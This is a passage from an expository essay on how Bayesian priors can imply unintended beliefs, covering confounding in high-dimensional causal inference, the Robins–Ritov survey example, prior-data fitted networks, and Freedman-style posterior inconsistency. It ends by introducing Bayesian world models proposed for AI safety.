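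Linero points out that selection bias is defined without reference to the characteristics, so recording more of them should not change beliefs about it. For example, ordering more blood tests does not make a hospital's doctors less likely to give a drug to the sickest patients.

Other common priors have the same problem. A spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient a high probability of being exactly zero, to reflect the belief that only a few characteristics matter. Suppose there are 200 uncorrelated characteristics, and the analyst expects five to matter for the outcome and five for the treatment. If the two priors are independent, there is an 88% chance that no characteristic matters for both, which would make the selection bias exactly zero. A Gaussian process prior on the outcome function can be even worse. Linero proved that for a popular choice of this prior, the variance of the selection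 bias can shrink exponentially as characteristics are added, whatever the treatment model is.

### What this does to the estimates

Enough data might correct the belief, but Linero showed that this does not happen when the number of characteristics grows in proportion to the number of patients. The priors on the outcome coefficients pull them towards zero, so the model leaves some of the characteristics' effect unexplained. The dose is correlated with what is left, and γ has a flat prior, so γ is free to absorb it. Li and colleagues trace the name for this effect, regularisation-induced confounding, to work by Hahn and others. (Regularisation means pulling estimates towards simple values such as zero.)

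Linero tested this in simulations with 200 patients and 1,000 characteristics, running each setting 200 times. He generated the outcome coefficients as a random list plus ω times the treatment coefficients, so ω controls the amount of confounding. The true effect γ was 2 in the settings below. The linked prior lets the outcome coefficients depend on the treatment model. Coverage is the share of 95% credible intervals that contained the true effect.

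| Confounding | Coverage, independent priors | Typical error, independent priors | Coverage, linked prior | Typical error, linked prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ω = 0) | 90% | 0.08 | 95% | 0.11 |
| ω a quarter the size of γ | 12% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.11 |
| ω = −γ | 0% | 0.96 | 96% | 0.11 |

Comparing outcomes at different doses without adjusting for the characteristics would have given a bias of about 0.25 in one confounded setting and 1 in the other. Adjusting for all 1,000 confounders with independent priors therefore removed almost none of the bias. Without confounding, the assumption behind the independent priors was correct, and they had the lowest error. The linked prior raised the typical error there from 0.08 to 0.11, a small increase compared with the errors it avoided in the confounded settings.

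The problem also appeared with only 20 characteristics. In another simulation, Linero used a Gaussian process to estimate a treatment effect of 3 from 250 patients. With five characteristics, the intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time and the typical error was 0.24. Adding 15 characteristics that affected neither the treatment nor the outcome reduced the first figure to 1% and raised the typical error to 4.35. A version that used the treatment probabilities had intervals that contained the true effect 94% of the time and an error of 0.29. Confounding was strong in this test because the chance of treatment depended on the same function of the characteristics as the outcome did.

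Correlations between characteristics weaken the effect. If 1,000 measurements mostly reflect five underlying factors, such as age and general health, the implied standard deviation of the selection bias is on the order of 1/√5 instead of 1/√1000. Medical measurements often overlap in this way, so independent priors may perform better in real studies than in the simulation with 1,000 unrelated characteristics. Linero found that they did perform better when characteristics were correlated, but that priors linked to the treatment model still consistently outperformed them.

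### Linking the outcome prior to the treatment model

Linero's linked prior centres the outcome coefficients on a multiple of the treatment coefficients:

β ~ N(ωφ, τ_β²I)

The identity matrix I means that the coefficients vary independently around their centres. The selection bias now has two parts. One comes from this independent variation and still shrinks like 1/√P. The other is aω(φ·φ)/(σ² + φ·φ), which does not shrink, so a prior on ω is effectively a prior on the selection bias. With a flat prior on ω, the data determine the estimate of how much confounding there is.

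In practice, the analyst fits the treatment model first, uses it to predict each patient's dose, and adds the prediction to the outcome model as one more characteristic, with coefficient ω. For spike-and-slab priors, Linero also tried including in the outcome model every characteristic that appeared to affect the treatment. In simulations with 200 patients and 200 characteristics, coverage in the confounded settings was 65% to 77% with independent priors and 93% to 95% with either repair.

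Li and colleagues report a conceptual objection to such repairs. The outcome model describes how patients respond, which arguably should not depend on how doctors choose treatments. But a prior describes what the analyst knows, and doctors' choices are evidence about how patients respond. If doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, they probably think blood pressure matters for recovery, and they may well be right.

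A more practical worry is that if the analyst fits the two models together, errors in the outcome model can distort the treatment model. Fitting the treatment model first avoids this, but Li and colleagues warn that the final intervals may then leave out the uncertainty in the treatment model. Linero replies that a prior for the outcome coefficients may depend on the patients' observed characteristics and treatments, so fitting the models in two stages does not break the rules of Bayesian inference.

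### A survey with known sampling probabilities

In 1997 James Robins and Yaacov Ritov published an example in which the analyst knows the selection probabilities exactly, but a posterior based on independent priors does not depend on them. Ritov and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of students. A university uses everything in its records to decide whom to interview, and a statistician wants to know what share of all the students are firstborn.

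The statistician has a random sample of n student records. For student i, Xᵢ is the record, Rᵢ is 1 if the university interviewed the student and 0 if not, and Yᵢ is 1 if the student is firstborn and 0 if not. The statistician sees Yᵢ only for interviewed students. A student with record x has a known probability g(x) of being interviewed and an unknown probability β(x) of being firstborn. Among students with the same record, being firstborn has no effect on the chance of an interview. The statistician wants to estimate θ, the average of β over all students.

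A simple weighting estimator, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, does this well:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ / g(Xᵢ)

If the university interviews a firstborn student who had a 1 in 4 chance of an interview, that student counts four times, to stand in for similar students it did not interview. For any record x, the expected value of RY/g is g(x)β(x)/g(x), which equals β(x), so the estimator is right on average however complicated β is. If nobody's chance of an interview is below 0.1, the estimator's standard deviation with 10,000 records is at most about 0.03.

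A Bayesian starts with a prior on the function β. The posterior is

p(β | data) ∝ p(β) × the product of β(Xᵢ)^Yᵢ (1 − β(Xᵢ))^(1−Yᵢ) over the interviewed students

The interview probabilities appear in the full likelihood only as a factor that does not involve β, so they cancel. If the prior on β does not depend on g, the posterior for β does not depend on g either.

This does no harm if β is simple enough. The statistician can then learn β from the interviewed students and average it over everyone's records. Ritov and colleagues note that this beats the weighting estimator when β follows a smooth model with few parameters. It becomes a problem when β is so irregular that the statistician can learn nothing from one student's answer about students with similar records.

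Ritov and colleagues use a case like this in a proof. Suppose the records fall into far more small groups than there are students in the sample. The chance of an interview is 3/4 in half of the groups and 1/4 in the other half, with no visible pattern. At one university, 5/8 of the students in every group are firstborn. At another, the firstborn share in each group equals that group's chance of an interview, so the overall share is 1/2.

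With 16,000 records, both universities would conduct about 8,000 interviews and find about 5,000 firstborn students. A statistician who does not use the interview probabilities sees the same counts at both and cannot tell that the true shares are 5/8 and 1/2. At the second university, the weighting estimator divides about 4,500 firstborn students by 3/4 and about 500 by 1/4, which gives 8,000 out of 16,000, or 1/2. At the first university it gives 5/8. Ritov and colleagues prove that without knowledge of g, no method can estimate θ consistently unless g or β is smooth enough. A Bayesian whose prior on β ignores g faces the same limit as someone who never learned g.

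Selection bias explains the failure. Here it equals the covariance of β and g across students, divided by the average of g. At the second university this is (1/16)/(1/2), or 1/8, which is the gap between 5/8 and 1/2. Suppose the statistician gives the firstborn share in each of a million equal-sized groups an independent uniform prior. The implied prior on the selection bias has a standard deviation of about 0.00014, so a bias of 1/8 is more than 800 standard deviations from zero.

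Ritov and colleagues defend the independent prior as a plausible description of belief, arguing that the statistician could choose a prior for β from the list of records alone and would have no reason to change it after learning g. This argument shows that the statistician has no reason to expect a positive association rather than a negative one, but it does not justify near-certainty that there is no association. Firstborn students might have slightly different grades from others, and the university might have used grades to choose whom to interview. A wide prior on the association, centred on zero, would describe the statistician's ignorance better.

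### A prior built from the sampling probabilities

Bayesians can also recover the weighting estimator by building g into the prior. Ritov and colleagues examine a prior of this kind, which follows a suggestion that Harmeling and Toussaint made in 2007. The firstborn share in group i has a beta distribution with mean pᵢ, where

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = τ / gᵢ

The parameter τ is unknown, and the same for all groups. The data determine τ mainly through the equation

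Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ) / gᵢ = 0

where the sum covers the interviewed students and gᵢ and pᵢ now belong to student i's group. Each student therefore has a weight of 1/gᵢ, as in the weighting estimator. The two estimates of θ differ by an amount of order 1/√n, which is no larger than ordinary sampling error.

At the second university, the equation gives τ = 0, so this prior leads to an estimated firstborn share of 1/2 in every group. That is correct for the students overall, but the true share is 75% among those with a high chance of an interview and 25% among the others. Like the prior designed for one weighted sum, this prior suits a single question. Ritov and colleagues point out that it gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the share among students whose chance of an interview is above some level. The formula is also hard to accept as a belief, since it requires the log-odds of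 being firstborn to have the same sign in every group.

Linero's approach addresses part of this criticism. The analyst adds an unknown smooth function of the interview probability to the outcome model and estimates its shape from the data. This function has only one input, so its prior does not force the selection bias towards zero as the number of characteristics grows. At the second university, the approach would estimate shares of about 75% and 25% and give the right answer for the groups and overall.

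Ritov and colleagues also complain that using the prior built from g fails to estimate the average of β². This seems unfair as a criticism of Bayesian methods, because no method could estimate that average without further assumptions. With at most one answer per group, the data cannot distinguish groups in which half the students are firstborn from a random mixture of groups in which all or none are.

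### Networks trained on synthetic data

A prior-data fitted network is a neural network trained to do approximate Bayesian inference. Its developers write a program that generates synthetic data sets, and they train the network to make predictions on them. The network can then make predictions on a real data set, with their uncertainty, without retraining. The data-generating program acts as the prior, so the network has an implied prior on confounding even if nobody chose one.

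Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured this implied prior for three networks. TabPFN makes general predictions from tables of data, while CausalPFN and CausalFM estimate treatment effects. For each network, they generated 512 data sets of 10,000 rows from its training prior, and repeated this with different numbers of characteristics. TabPFN's program does not generate treatments, so they added treatment assignments in the same style. They then computed the amount of observed confounding in each data set:

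Δ = the true average treatment effect − the difference between the treated and untreated averages

The values of Δ were highly concentrated around zero for all three networks. Their spread changed little as the number of characteristics grew, unlike with Gaussian processes. So the networks do not have the problem that Linero found, but their priors still favour weak confounding. Melnychuk and colleagues measured Δ after scaling the outcome to have a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the hospital example has a Δ of about 0.6. They suggest that CausalPFN's estimates may need little correction when Δ is between −0.25 and 0.25, and a study of that hospital's drug would fall well outside that range.

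The researchers could not calculate how far the prior biases a given estimate, because the generating programs and the networks are too complex. If the synthetic data cover a wide enough range of confounding, a network's estimate can still approach the true effect as the study's sample grows. But the bias may shrink more slowly than the credible interval narrows, in which case the interval may miss the true effect even in a large study.

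Their remedy, the one-step posterior correction, comes from earlier work by Yiu and others and does not require retraining the network. The analyst draws from the posterior an outcome function μ, which gives expected outcomes with and without treatment, and a function π, which gives each patient's probability of treatment. The uncorrected estimate is the average of μ₁(X) − μ₀(X). The correction adds the average of

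(A − π(X)) / [π(X)(1 − π(X))] × (Y − μ_A(X))

where A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. This term uses the outcome model's errors on the observed patients. It divides a treated patient's error by the probability of treatment, and subtracts an untreated patient's error divided by the probability of no treatment. The analyst repeats this for many posterior draws, with random weights on the patients, to get a corrected posterior.

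Suppose an outcome model for the hospital ignores severity and predicts a 50% chance of recovery for every treated patient and 70% for every untreated one. Without correction, it estimates that the drug lowers recovery by 20 points. If the analyst knows that severe cases have an 80% chance of treatment and mild cases 20%, the correction adds 15 points from the treated patients and 15 from the untreated, which brings the estimate to the true effect of +10 points.

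The correction works even when neither function is exact, because its remaining error depends on the product of the errors in μ and π. Melnychuk and colleagues use a theorem by Yiu and others to show that the corrected posterior agrees in large samples with the best standard non-Bayesian method if this product shrinks faster than 1/√n and some further conditions hold. One of these conditions is that no patient's probability of treatment is too close to 0 or 1.

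TabPFN met the requirement on the product only approximately. In tests with synthetic data, a measure of the remaining error fell at first but rose again above about 5,000 training rows, apparently because the network estimated treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 badly. Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that current networks are mainly useful for medium-sized data sets. The method also needs posterior draws of whole functions, but these networks only provide separate predictions for each patient, so an additional procedure must reconstruct the functions.

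The corrected estimates usually did better on synthetic data with strong confounding, but results on 77 benchmark data sets were mixed. With TabPFN, two corrected versions came closest to the large-sample target in 33% and 38% of runs, compared with 15% and 14% for the two uncorrected versions. With one setting of CausalPFN, however, the uncorrected estimate was closest in 54% of runs, and the two corrected versions in 19% and 27%. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark's levels of confounding, which match those in the networks' training data. The correction applies only to quantities such as the average effect. Extending it to effects that vary from patient to patient, which doctors often care about more, is still an open problem.

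## Infinitely many parameters and posteriors that converge to the wrong answer

In many of the examples so far, enough data about each unknown would have corrected the prior. That took a couple of hundred households in each of the ten towns, and about 100 measurements of every mean for the sum of 100 squared means. But more data may not correct the prior when the unknown is a whole curve or probability distribution, such as the distribution of survival times after an operation, because no finite list of numbers describes it completely. Statisticians call such models nonparametric, although in effect they have infinitely many parameters. Their posteriors can concentrate more and more tightly around a wrong answer as data accumulate, even if the prior gave some probability to every neighbourhood of the right one.

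### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

A posterior is consistent at a true parameter value if, as data from that value accumulate, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it tends to 1. In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under very general conditions, if the true value is drawn from the analyst's own prior and the observations are generated independently from it, the posterior is consistent at that value with probability 1. The main condition is that different parameter values imply different distributions for the data.

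*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. An infinite sequence of observations reveals the truth, because the long-run frequency of every event matches its probability. The posterior mean of any quantity is a forecast that the analyst revises after each observation. By the martingale convergence theorem, these forecasts converge to the one the analyst would make with all the data, which is the quantity's true value.

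However, "with probability 1" refers to the prior. If the prior puts all its probability on a single value, Doob's theorem still holds, but the posterior is wrong whenever the truth is anything else. Miller replies that this is a problem only for badly chosen priors. With finitely many parameters, the analyst can choose a prior density that is positive everywhere, and the exceptions, the parameter values for which the posterior fails to converge to the truth, then have a total volume of zero. But Miller accepts that with infinitely many parameters the exceptions can form a very large set, even under a prior that seems well chosen.

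Infinite-dimensional spaces have no natural measure of volume, and which sets are negligible depends on the prior. Even with millions of unknowns, two slightly different priors put the average in almost separate ranges. With infinitely many towns, independent uniform priors make it certain that the average share is exactly 0.5, while independent priors with a mean of 0.6 make it certain that the average is exactly 0.6. Each prior therefore gives zero probability to the set of worlds that has probability one under the other. Doob's theorem leaves open whether the posterior converges to the right answer in the worlds to which its prior gives zero probability.

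### Schwartz's condition

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that guarantees consistency at a specific truth. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution P₀ to another distribution P:

D(P₀ ‖ P) = ∫ p₀(x) log [p₀(x) / p(x)] dx

This is the average amount by which the log-probability of an observation under the truth exceeds its log-probability under P. If the divergence is 0.01, then 1,000 observations are typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the truth as under P. Schwartz requires the prior to give positive probability to the set of distributions P with D(P₀ ‖ P) < ε, for every ε > 0.

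Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, split the proof into two parts. The first concerns distributions whose divergence from the truth is below ε. After n observations, their likelihoods are lower than the truth's by a factor of at most about e^(εn), so together they keep a weight of at least about e^(−εn) times their prior probability. The second concerns a set of wrong distributions that a statistical test can distinguish from the truth with an error rate that falls like e^(−βn). This set has a total weight of at most about e^(−βn). Since ε can be as small as we like, we can choose it below β, and the posterior probability of the wrong set then goes to zero.

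Whether such tests exist depends on what counts as close. In the weak sense, two distributions are close if every bounded continuous function has nearly the same average under both. Suitable tests always exist for this kind of closeness, so Schwartz's condition on the prior is enough by itself. For stricter kinds, the analyst must also limit how much prior probability goes to very complicated distributions.

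A prior can have full support in the weak sense and still fail Schwartz's condition. For example, the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is close in the weak sense to a distribution that gives probability 1/1000 to each of 1,000 evenly spaced points in that interval, because smooth functions have almost the same average under both. But an observation from the uniform distribution will almost surely fall between those points, where the second distribution puts no probability. The divergence is therefore infinite, and one observation rules out the second distribution.

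*Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* (Coram, 2002) describes a one-parameter model, also constructed by Schwartz, in which maximum likelihood converges to the truth but some posteriors do not. As the parameter approaches its true value, the density gets closer to the true density in the ordinary sense, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density grows. The posterior fails to converge to the truth if the prior probability near the true value shrinks too quickly.

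Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, considers observations that fall in an interval of length 1 whose location is unknown. Any shift of the interval rules out some observations that were possible before, so the divergence is always infinite and no prior meets the condition. The posterior is still consistent, because the smallest and largest observations narrow down where the interval lies.

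### Freedman's counterexamples

David Freedman made the problem famous in 1963 by studying observations that are positive integers. If only finitely many values are possible, the posterior is consistent at every distribution in the support of the prior. Freedman showed that this can fail when infinitely many values are possible.

In a simpler example, the positive integer k has true probability 2⁻ᵏ. The analyst gives 99% probability to a distribution P that is identical except that it rules out the number 20, whose true probability is about one in a million. The other 1% goes to Q, in which k has probability (1/3)(2/3)^(k−1). Q is clearly wrong, but it allows every positive integer. The posterior soon puts almost all its probability on P, and the predictions are excellent. But after about a million observations on average, a 20 turns up, which rules out P and leaves Q with posterior probability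 1 for ever.

This prior allows only two distributions, so it does not have full support. Freedman's prior includes an infinite sequence of distributions that approaches the truth, and another that approaches a wrong distribution. As data accumulate, they favour distributions further along the first sequence. But Freedman makes the prior probabilities in that sequence fall so quickly that the second sequence always has more posterior probability, and the posterior converges to the wrong distribution. If the probabilities fall more slowly, the posterior is consistent.

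Kleijn reports the objection that Freedman needed to know the true distribution to build this prior, so his example showed only that one could arrange unfortunate circumstances. Freedman answered this in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a true distribution and a prior. He proved that the pairs with a consistent posterior form a meagre set, which topologists treat as negligible. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many sets, none of which is dense in any region. For all pairs outside some meagre set, the expected posterior probability of any open set of distributions, however far from the truth, comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again, so the posterior does not settle even on a wrong answer.

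Doob's theorem and Freedman's do not contradict each other, because a meagre (topologically negligible) set can still have probability 1. One example is the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are half ones in the long run. A number drawn uniformly has this property with probability 1, but the set is meagre. Changing only digits far along the expansion hardly moves a number, yet changing enough of them can push the running share of ones as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

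Nobody chooses a prior at random from the space of all priors, so Freedman's 1965 theorem is weak evidence of how often real analyses fail. Kleijn argues that the theorem justifies only the conclusion that the analyst's prior must satisfy some further condition, and notes that Schwartz had already found one when the theorem appeared.

### A vague prior on the weight of a guess

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, gives an example that needs no special construction. It uses the Dirichlet process, which Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973 as a prior for an unknown distribution P. The analyst supplies a guess H for the distribution and a positive number α, called the concentration. If we divide the possible values into sets A₁, …, A_M, the probabilities of these sets have a Dirichlet prior:

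(P(A₁), …, P(A_M)) ~ Dirichlet(αH(A₁), …, αH(A_M))

After N observations, the expected distribution under a Dirichlet process prior is a weighted average of the guess H, with weight α/(α + N), and the observed frequencies, with weight N/(α + N). So α works like a number of imaginary observations in favour of the guess. If α is fixed, the weight on the guess goes to zero as data accumulate. If H has full support, so does the Dirichlet process, in the weak sense.

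Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the distribution of survival times after an operation. The analyst guesses that half the patients survive for five years, but the true figure is 90%. If α is 100, then after 10,000 patients the guess has a weight of 1%, and the estimate is 89.6%.

An analyst who is unsure how far to trust the guess may prefer to put a prior on α and let the data decide. This leads to trouble because every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so repeated values are likely. Given the first j observations, the next one is a new draw from H with probability α/(α + j), and otherwise it repeats an earlier value. Exact survival times never repeat. The likelihood for α is then the probability that N observations are all different:

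L(α) = α/α × α/(α + 1) × … × α/(α + N − 1)

This probability always increases with α. For 1,000 patients, it is about 10⁻²⁵⁶⁸ if α is 1, about 10⁻¹⁶⁸ if α is 1,000, and 0.7% if α is 100,000. The data therefore favour large values of α, and so a large weight on the guess, even if the survival times look nothing like it.

Only the prior on α can limit this. Write t for α/N. When N is large, the log-likelihood is approximately −N × I(t), where

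I(t) = (1 + t) log(1 + 1/t) − 1

An exponential prior with rate c has a density proportional to exp(−cα), which adds −cNt to the log-likelihood. The log-posterior is then approximately −N[I(t) + ct]. Since both terms are proportional to N, the best value of t does not depend on the sample size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/t − log(1 + 1/t) = c

For c = 1, the solution is t = 0.466, since 1/t is 2.146 and log(1 + 1/t) is 1.146. The long-run weight on the guess is t/(1 + t), or 32%. With 1,000 patients, the posterior for α is centred near 466, although the prior mean was 1 and the prior probability of a value at least that large was about 10⁻²⁰².

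| Prior on α | Long-run weight on the guess | Long-run estimate of five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 0% | 90% |
| Exponential, c = 1 (mean 1) | 32% | 77% |
| Exponential, c = 0.1 (mean 10) | 66% | 64% |
| Exponential, c = 0.01 (mean 100) | 87% | 55% |
| Half-Cauchy | 100% | 50% |

A vaguer exponential prior gives a worse result. With c = 0.01 and 10,000 patients, the posterior puts almost all its probability on five-year survival rates within half a percentage point of 55%, even though about 9,000 of the patients survived that long.

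The half-Cauchy prior, often chosen for its heavy tails, is worse. Its log-density falls so slowly that it barely limits α, whose most probable value is about N²/4. As the number of patients grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the weight of the data falls from 0.4% to 0.04%.

The half-normal prior is consistent because its log-density falls with the square of α, which eventually outweighs the likelihood. The best value of α is then about σ√N, where σ is the prior's scale, so it shrinks as a fraction of N. But the correction can be slow. With σ = 100, the guess still has a weight of about 60% after 1,000 patients and 8% after a million.

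Neither Doob's theorem nor Schwartz's helps here, because the prior gives zero probability to the set of all continuous distributions, and the divergence from a continuous truth to any discrete distribution is infinite. Ferguson and two colleagues had described a special case in 1992, in which half the prior is on a Dirichlet process and half is on the guess being exactly right. If α is 1, ten different observations multiply the odds in favour of the guess by 10!, or about 3.6 million, whatever the ten values are.

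Linero found this mistake while reviewing a paper. The analyst had many related distributions with a shared guess and α, and wanted to express ignorance about how much weight to give the guess. The same strategy works well for a list of normal means, where the analyst can learn from the data how strongly to pull the means together. Linero notes that many statisticians know of the older counterexamples but not their details, so they naturally assume that inconsistency happens only in contrived cases.

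One remedy is to choose α by how well the model predicts observations left out of the fit, which is not a Bayesian method. Another is a Dirichlet process mixture, which replaces each point of the discrete distribution with a smooth curve. The model then no longer expects repeated observations, and a proper prior on α does not cause this problem. (Rounding the survival times to whole days would not be a good remedy. It would create ties and lower the estimate of α, but the weight on the guess would then depend on how precisely the hospital records time.)

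### Two wrong answers for one location

Diaconis and Freedman's best-known counterexample, from 1986, has a similar cause. An instrument measures an unknown quantity θ with errors, and the analyst assumes only that the errors are symmetric around zero. The prior for θ is standard normal. Independently of θ, the error distribution has a Dirichlet process prior, centered on a Cauchy distribution and modified to be symmetric (Chae, 2015, *The Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Models with Symmetric Error*).

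Each choice looks reasonable, but when θ is 0, the posterior concentrates around two wrong values, γ and −γ, for some smooth, symmetric error distributions with their highest point at zero.

Because the data contain no repeated values, the posterior for θ is nearly the same as if the analyst knew the errors came from the Cauchy guess. (The model also allows two errors of equal size and opposite sign, but this makes little difference in large samples.) The posterior therefore puts the most weight near the value of θ that minimizes the average of log(1 + (x − θ)²), which is the negative log of the Cauchy density, up to a constant.

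Suppose θ is 0 and the errors form three narrow clusters, with 40% near −10, 20% near 0 and 40% near 10. If the middle cluster is less than half as wide as the others, the density is highest at zero. The average at θ = 0 is 0.8 × log 101, or 3.69. At both θ = 10 and θ = −10, it is 0.2 × log 101 + 0.4 × log 401, or 3.32. Over 1,000 observations, this difference favours 10 or −10 over 0 by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁰, while the normal prior favours 0 by a factor of only about 10²². The posterior concentrates near 10 or −10, depending on which happens to have more observations near it, and this can change as more data arrive.

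A plot of the data would show three clusters arranged symmetrically around 0. If the guess had been a normal distribution, the same reasoning would have led to the sample average, which does converge to 0. The Cauchy distribution is a common choice for protection against outliers, but here 80% of the observations are far from the centre, and it treats half of those as outliers.

Unlike Freedman's 1963 prior, this one doesn't depend on the truth. But the failure occurs only when the truth is unusual, and it doesn't show that the prior is bad for error distributions with a single peak. Choi and Ramamoorthi report that, because of this failure, Diaconis and Freedman suggested studying natural priors to find out where each one is consistent, instead of looking for priors that are consistent at every possible truth.

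### When every probability is one half

Diaconis and Freedman found another failure in binary regression, where the analyst wants to know how the probability of success depends on a variable x between 0 and 1. Their prior, as Coram describes it, puts a distribution on a level K, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. At level k, the analyst divides the interval into 2ᵏ equal pieces and gives each piece an independent success probability, uniform between 0 and 1.

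The posterior is consistent at every possible function except perhaps the one that equals 1/2 everywhere. It is inconsistent there if the prior on K has a heavy enough tail. This is surprising because level 0 contains only constant functions, including this one.

Suppose the true probability of success is 1/2 at every x, and the analyst has a million observations at random values of x. Level 0 has a single unknown probability, and the uniform prior spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1, although the data agree only with values very close to 1/2. The data are therefore only about 0.00125 times as probable at level 0 as under the truth. At level 40, the interval has about a trillion pieces, and almost every observation is alone in its piece. A uniform prior gives a single observation a 50% chance of success, so the data are about as probable at level 40 as under the truth.

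If each level has 0.9 times the prior probability of the one before, level 0 has a prior probability of 10%, and levels 40 and above have 1.5% in total. Multiplying these priors by how well the levels predict the data gives 0.000125 for level 0 and about 0.015 for the high levels. So about 99% of the posterior is on functions that jump at random between 0 and 1 from one tiny piece to the next.

For N observations, level 0 loses a factor proportional to 1/√N. Pieces containing two observations become rare only when there are about N² pieces, which happens at level 2 log₂ N. If each level has r times the prior probability of the one before, the levels from there up have a total prior probability of N^(2 log₂ r). They dominate the posterior as N grows if this shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, which happens when r is greater than 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84. If the truth is any other function, these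 high levels still predict a 50% chance for nearly every observation, and their posterior probability soon falls sharply.

The prediction for one new case is still 50%, because the random success probabilities average out. But the posterior is wrong about how cases are related. For two new cases at the same x, it gives a probability of about 1/3 that both succeed, when the right answer is 1/4.

This is a warning about the common claim that Bayesian inference automatically penalises complicated models. Coram quotes a textbook by Denison, Holmes, Mallick and Smith that relies on this penalty and recommends treating models of every size as equally likely, without considering whether the results might be inconsistent. In Diaconis and Freedman's example, the penalty first rises with complexity and then disappears, because when a model has far more parameters than observations, the data provide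 no information about most of the parameters.

### Credible sets that miss the truth

Even when a posterior is consistent, its credible sets may be unreliable. In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior is approximately normal when the sample is large, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It is centred on an estimate that is as precise as possible, and its spread matches that estimate's sampling error, so a 95% credible set contains the truth in about 95% of repeated samples. Chae cites Cox and Freedman for examples with infinitely many parameters in which this fails.

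Freedman's 1999 paper studied an endless list of unknowns μ₁, μ₂, …, each measured once with independent normal noise of variance 1/n. Suppose the prior on μᵢ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/i. The posterior variance of μᵢ is then 1/(n + i²). Let R² be the squared distance between the list of unknowns and the list of posterior means. Under the posterior, R² has approximately

mean = π / (2√n), standard deviation = √(π/2) / n^(3/4)

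The mean of R² goes to zero as n grows, so the posterior is consistent. But the standard deviation shrinks faster than the mean, so nearly all the posterior probability ends up on values of R² within a small percentage of the mean. This is concentration of measure again, because R² is a sum of many independent contributions. With n = 10,000, the mean is 0.0157 and the standard deviation is 0.00125, so a ball around the posterior means with a squared radius of 0.0178 has 95% posterior probability.

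Now suppose each μᵢ is actually 1.22/i or −1.22/i. Each value is only 1.22 prior standard deviations from zero, so no single one would look odd. But the squared distance between the truth and the posterior means now averages 0.0196 over repetitions of the measurements, and the 95% ball contains the truth only about 7% of the time. With n = 1,000,000, the ball almost never contains the truth, although both the ball and the error are much smaller.

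This prior gives zero probability to lists whose values are all 1.22 standard deviations from zero, but Freedman showed that coverage also goes wrong for truths drawn from the prior itself. Coverage averaged over all such truths must be 95%. For almost any one of them, however, it drifts up and down as n grows, and at rare sample sizes it comes arbitrarily close to zero. In this example the drift is usually mild, with coverage between about 84% and 99%. A truth that differs slightly from the prior in the same direction everywhere is a much greater danger in practice.

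One repair is to enlarge the credible set. Kleijn proves that, under a weaker condition on the prior than Schwartz's, suitably enlarged credible sets contain the truth with probability tending to 1. In the example above, doubling the ball's radius would be enough for large n if the true values were less than about 2.6 prior standard deviations from zero. But the larger set gives a less precise answer when the prior was right.

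### Priors that work

Since the 1980s, statisticians have found many consistent nonparametric priors, often by checking Schwartz's condition or a refinement of it. Dirichlet process mixtures of normal curves are the most widely used example. Chae cites a proof by Ghosal and van der Vaart that, if the true density has two continuous derivatives, the error under a suitable mixture prior shrinks like n^(−2/5) log n. This is slower than the best possible rate, n^(−2/5), only by a factor of log n.

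The same kind of prior solves Diaconis and Freedman's location problem. Chae proves that if the prior on the error distribution is a symmetrised Dirichlet process mixture of normals, the posterior for θ satisfies the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The result extends to linear regression and to models with random differences between groups. For binary regression, Coram studies a prior that cuts the interval at random points, and proves that the posterior is consistent whatever the true function is, even if it equals one half everywhere, provided the prior on the number of pieces meets certain conditions.

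Castillo and Nickl recovered a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for infinitely many parameters by using a distance that gives later unknowns less weight. Freedman's R² weights an error in the ten-thousandth unknown as much as the same error in the first. In Castillo and Nickl's distance, a few early unknowns dominate, and the data determine those well.

These results show that an analyst can find a reliable prior for infinitely many parameters, but they don't guarantee that an arbitrary vague prior is reliable. Most of them concern independent observations from one unknown distribution or curve, and each covers a particular class of truths. An analyst who changes the prior, even by giving a heavier tail to one number such as α, has to check the conditions again.

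The theorem mentioned earlier is a more general defence. If some estimator always gets close to the truth, so does the posterior, except on a set of truths with almost no prior probability. Ritov and colleagues proved a version for errors of order 1/√n, in which the set of exceptions has prior probability zero, as in Doob's theorem. The proof treats the truth as a draw from the prior and compares it with a draw from the posterior. Given the data, the two draws have the same distribution. The estimator is close to the first draw, so it must also be close to the second, and the two draws are therefore close to each other.

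Ritov sums up such results by saying that Bayesian methods are consistent "only on their own terms". Independent priors failed badly in the survey with known sampling probabilities, but the theorem still applies there because those priors gave essentially no probability to the truths that caused the failure.

Ritov and colleagues use a simple prior to show how much such a guarantee can leave out. Under this prior, k numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation. In a long list of normal draws, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean is about three times the square of the variance. The prior probability that this ratio is below 2.5 is 0.82 when k is 5, 0.27 when k is 50, and 0.0025 when k is 500. A long list of evenly spaced numbers has a ratio of 1.8, so a prior that looks vague about each number nearly rules out such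 a list.

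## Large world models and the outcomes nobody set a prior on

In most of the cases so far, a wrong implied belief led to a bad estimate. Some AI researchers want to use far larger Bayesian models to prove that powerful AI systems are safe. The most important outcome in such a model may be a disaster involving thousands of its parts, and the builders may never have chosen a prior for it.

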